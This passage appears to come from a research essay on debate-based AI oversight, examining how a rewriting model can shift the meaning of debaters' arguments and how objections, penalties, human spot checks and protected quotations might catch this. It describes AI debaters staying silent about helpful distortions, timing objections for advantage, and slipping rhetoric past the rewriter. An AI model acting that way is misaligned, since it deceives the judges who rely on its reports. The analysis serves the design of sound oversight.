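If two checkers each miss 30% of shifts in meaning, both will miss 9% of them if their errors are independent, 13% if their errors have a correlation of 0.2, and about 25% if the correlation is 0.77. At 0.77, the second checker catches only a sixth of the shifts that the first one misses. Forecasting is a different task from comparing texts, so the correlation for comparing texts could be much lower. A developer could measure it by planting known shifts.

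*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence against the worry. Four leading models translated medical documents into eight languages, and the study compared back-translations by the same model with back-translations by the others. The average similarity to the original was 0.950 with the same model and 0.949 with a different one, so using one model in both directions did not noticeably inflate the scores. But the scores came from comparing embeddings, and they can stay high when a hedge disappears. The test also can't reveal a blind spot that all four models share.

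### Letting the debaters object

In the third design, each debater reads its original next to the rewrite and can object to any passage before the judge sees it. The debater is in much the same position as the physician because it wrote the source. If the objection succeeds, the rewriter corrects the passage and the judge reads only the corrected version. No experiment seems to have tested this design, so the case for it depends on the debaters' incentives.

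Only one debater can win, so a change in meaning that helps one usually hurts the other. If the rewriter weakens "the trial definitely excluded people over 80" to "may have excluded", the debater who wrote it has good reason to object. If the rewriter drops "probably" from the argument for the drug, the debater for the drug benefits and will stay silent. Its opponent has a reason to object, but can't tell that the word was dropped without seeing the original. Each debater therefore needs both versions of both arguments.

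The opponent may still stay silent when a rewrite omits the exception for kidney disease, because attacking the overbroad claim in its next turn may do more damage than objecting. The debater for the drug could prevent this by reporting the change itself, even though the overbroad claim sounds better at first. The developer should close objections before the next turn begins. Otherwise, the debater can keep the benefit of the overbroad claim and object only if the opponent attacks it.

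A penalty for failed objections would discourage debaters from disputing faithful rewrites, but it has to be the right size. Let *g* be the gain in a debater's chance of winning if its objection succeeds, *p* the chance of success, and *c* the penalty for an objection that fails, measured in the same units as *g*. Objecting pays when *pg* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or

*c* < *pg* / (1 − *p*)

Suppose correcting a real shift is worth 3 percentage points and a successful false objection is worth 4. The range of penalties that work then depends on how accurately someone rules on the objections.

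| | Real objections upheld | False objections upheld | Penalty that deters false objections | Penalty that also deters real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate rulings | 80% | 10% | Over 0.4 points | Over 12 points |
| Poor rulings | 60% | 40% | Over 2.7 points | Over 4.5 points |

Almost any moderate penalty works if rulings are accurate, but few do if rulings are poor. In that case, any penalty high enough to stop false objections would also stop debaters from reporting a real shift worth only 1 point. The developer can also reduce the gain from false objections by correcting only what the rewrite claims and never restoring the debater's original wording.

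The judge can't make these rulings without reading the originals. Michael and colleagues printed instructions for AI debates in which debaters could concede, challenge or ignore an objection, and the other side could keep raising it. That suits a dispute about the question the judge is there to decide. But when the debaters disagree about what one of them originally wrote, more argument only gives the judge two conflicting accounts and no way to choose between them.

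A separate human checker is a better choice. Because the objection identifies the passage, the checker only has to decide whether its meaning changed, not search two whole texts for a missing word. A model could do this for less money, but if it misses the same changes in meaning as the rewriter, it will reject valid objections to them.

Some shifts in meaning will go unreported because neither debater notices them, which is most likely when the debaters and the rewriter are versions of the same model. Others will go unreported because they don't affect who wins. Suppose both debaters accept that a drug trial covered only people over 65, and they argue about the drug's price. If the rewriter changes "over 65" to "older", neither gains by objecting, but a health service that acts on the rewrite might fund the drug for people of 60. A shift can also make the judge less confident without changing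 the verdict, which matters to anyone who relies on the judge's confidence. Debaters' objections therefore can't replace random spot checks by someone with no stake in the result.

### Passages that the rewriter can't change

Software can prevent some shifts in meaning instead of detecting them. Before the rewriting, it replaces each quotation, number and stated level of confidence with a placeholder. The rewriter can move the placeholders but can't change what they stand for. The software then restores the original text, so the judge reads those passages exactly as the debater wrote them.

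Chen and colleagues found a fixed rule more reliable than an instruction. They wanted a model to lengthen sentences without changing the claims, but it kept adding phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. Revising the prompt three times didn't stop this. They then had a program reject any output that contained a phrase from a list of them, and the share of sentences that most annotators thought had changed in meaning fell from 67.4% to 10.9%. Each figure comes from only 46 sentences, and there was still some disagreement about what counted as a change.

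Earlier debate experiments guarded against misquotation by debaters rather than by a rewriter. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debaters marked their quotations from a story that the judge had not read. A program searched the story for the exact words, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and labelled each quotation as verified or unverified. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) instructed AI judges not to trust unverified quotations. Rahman and colleagues had debaters give a source link with each piece of evidence, and told them that misrepresenting the evidence would count against them.

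Standardisation would need this check, which confirms that the debater quoted the source correctly, and a second one, which confirms that the quotation in the rewrite matches the one in the original. Neither requires the judge to see the debater's surrounding prose.

An exact quotation can still mislead if the rewriter changes the words around it. A debater might write that the trial "does not support the investigators' claim of 'a clear benefit'", and the rewriter might return "the investigators report 'a clear benefit'", so that the debater now seems to endorse the claim. The rewriter can also keep a number but attach it to the wrong group of patients, or keep "probably" but put it in the wrong place. In "patients who probably took the drug regularly had fewer strokes", the doubt is about whether patients took the drug regularly instead of about the result.

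Debaters could also use protected passages to get rhetoric past the rewriter. If the software protected everything in quotation marks, a debater could put its most emotive phrases there. The developer can limit protection to quotations that the program finds in a source, but a debater can still quote the most vivid sentence available. Numerical probabilities leave less room for style than phrases such as "beyond any serious doubt", though a debater can still exaggerate them.

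Protecting more of the text prevents more shifts in meaning but leaves less text to standardise. Protecting only numbers and quotations would prevent few of the changes a rewriter could make to the drug argument. To preserve its full meaning, the software would also have to protect the attribution to the investigators, the comparison with patients who often missed doses, the exception for kidney disease and the reason for funding the drug. Together with the age limit and "probably", these make up more than half of the argument's 43 words.
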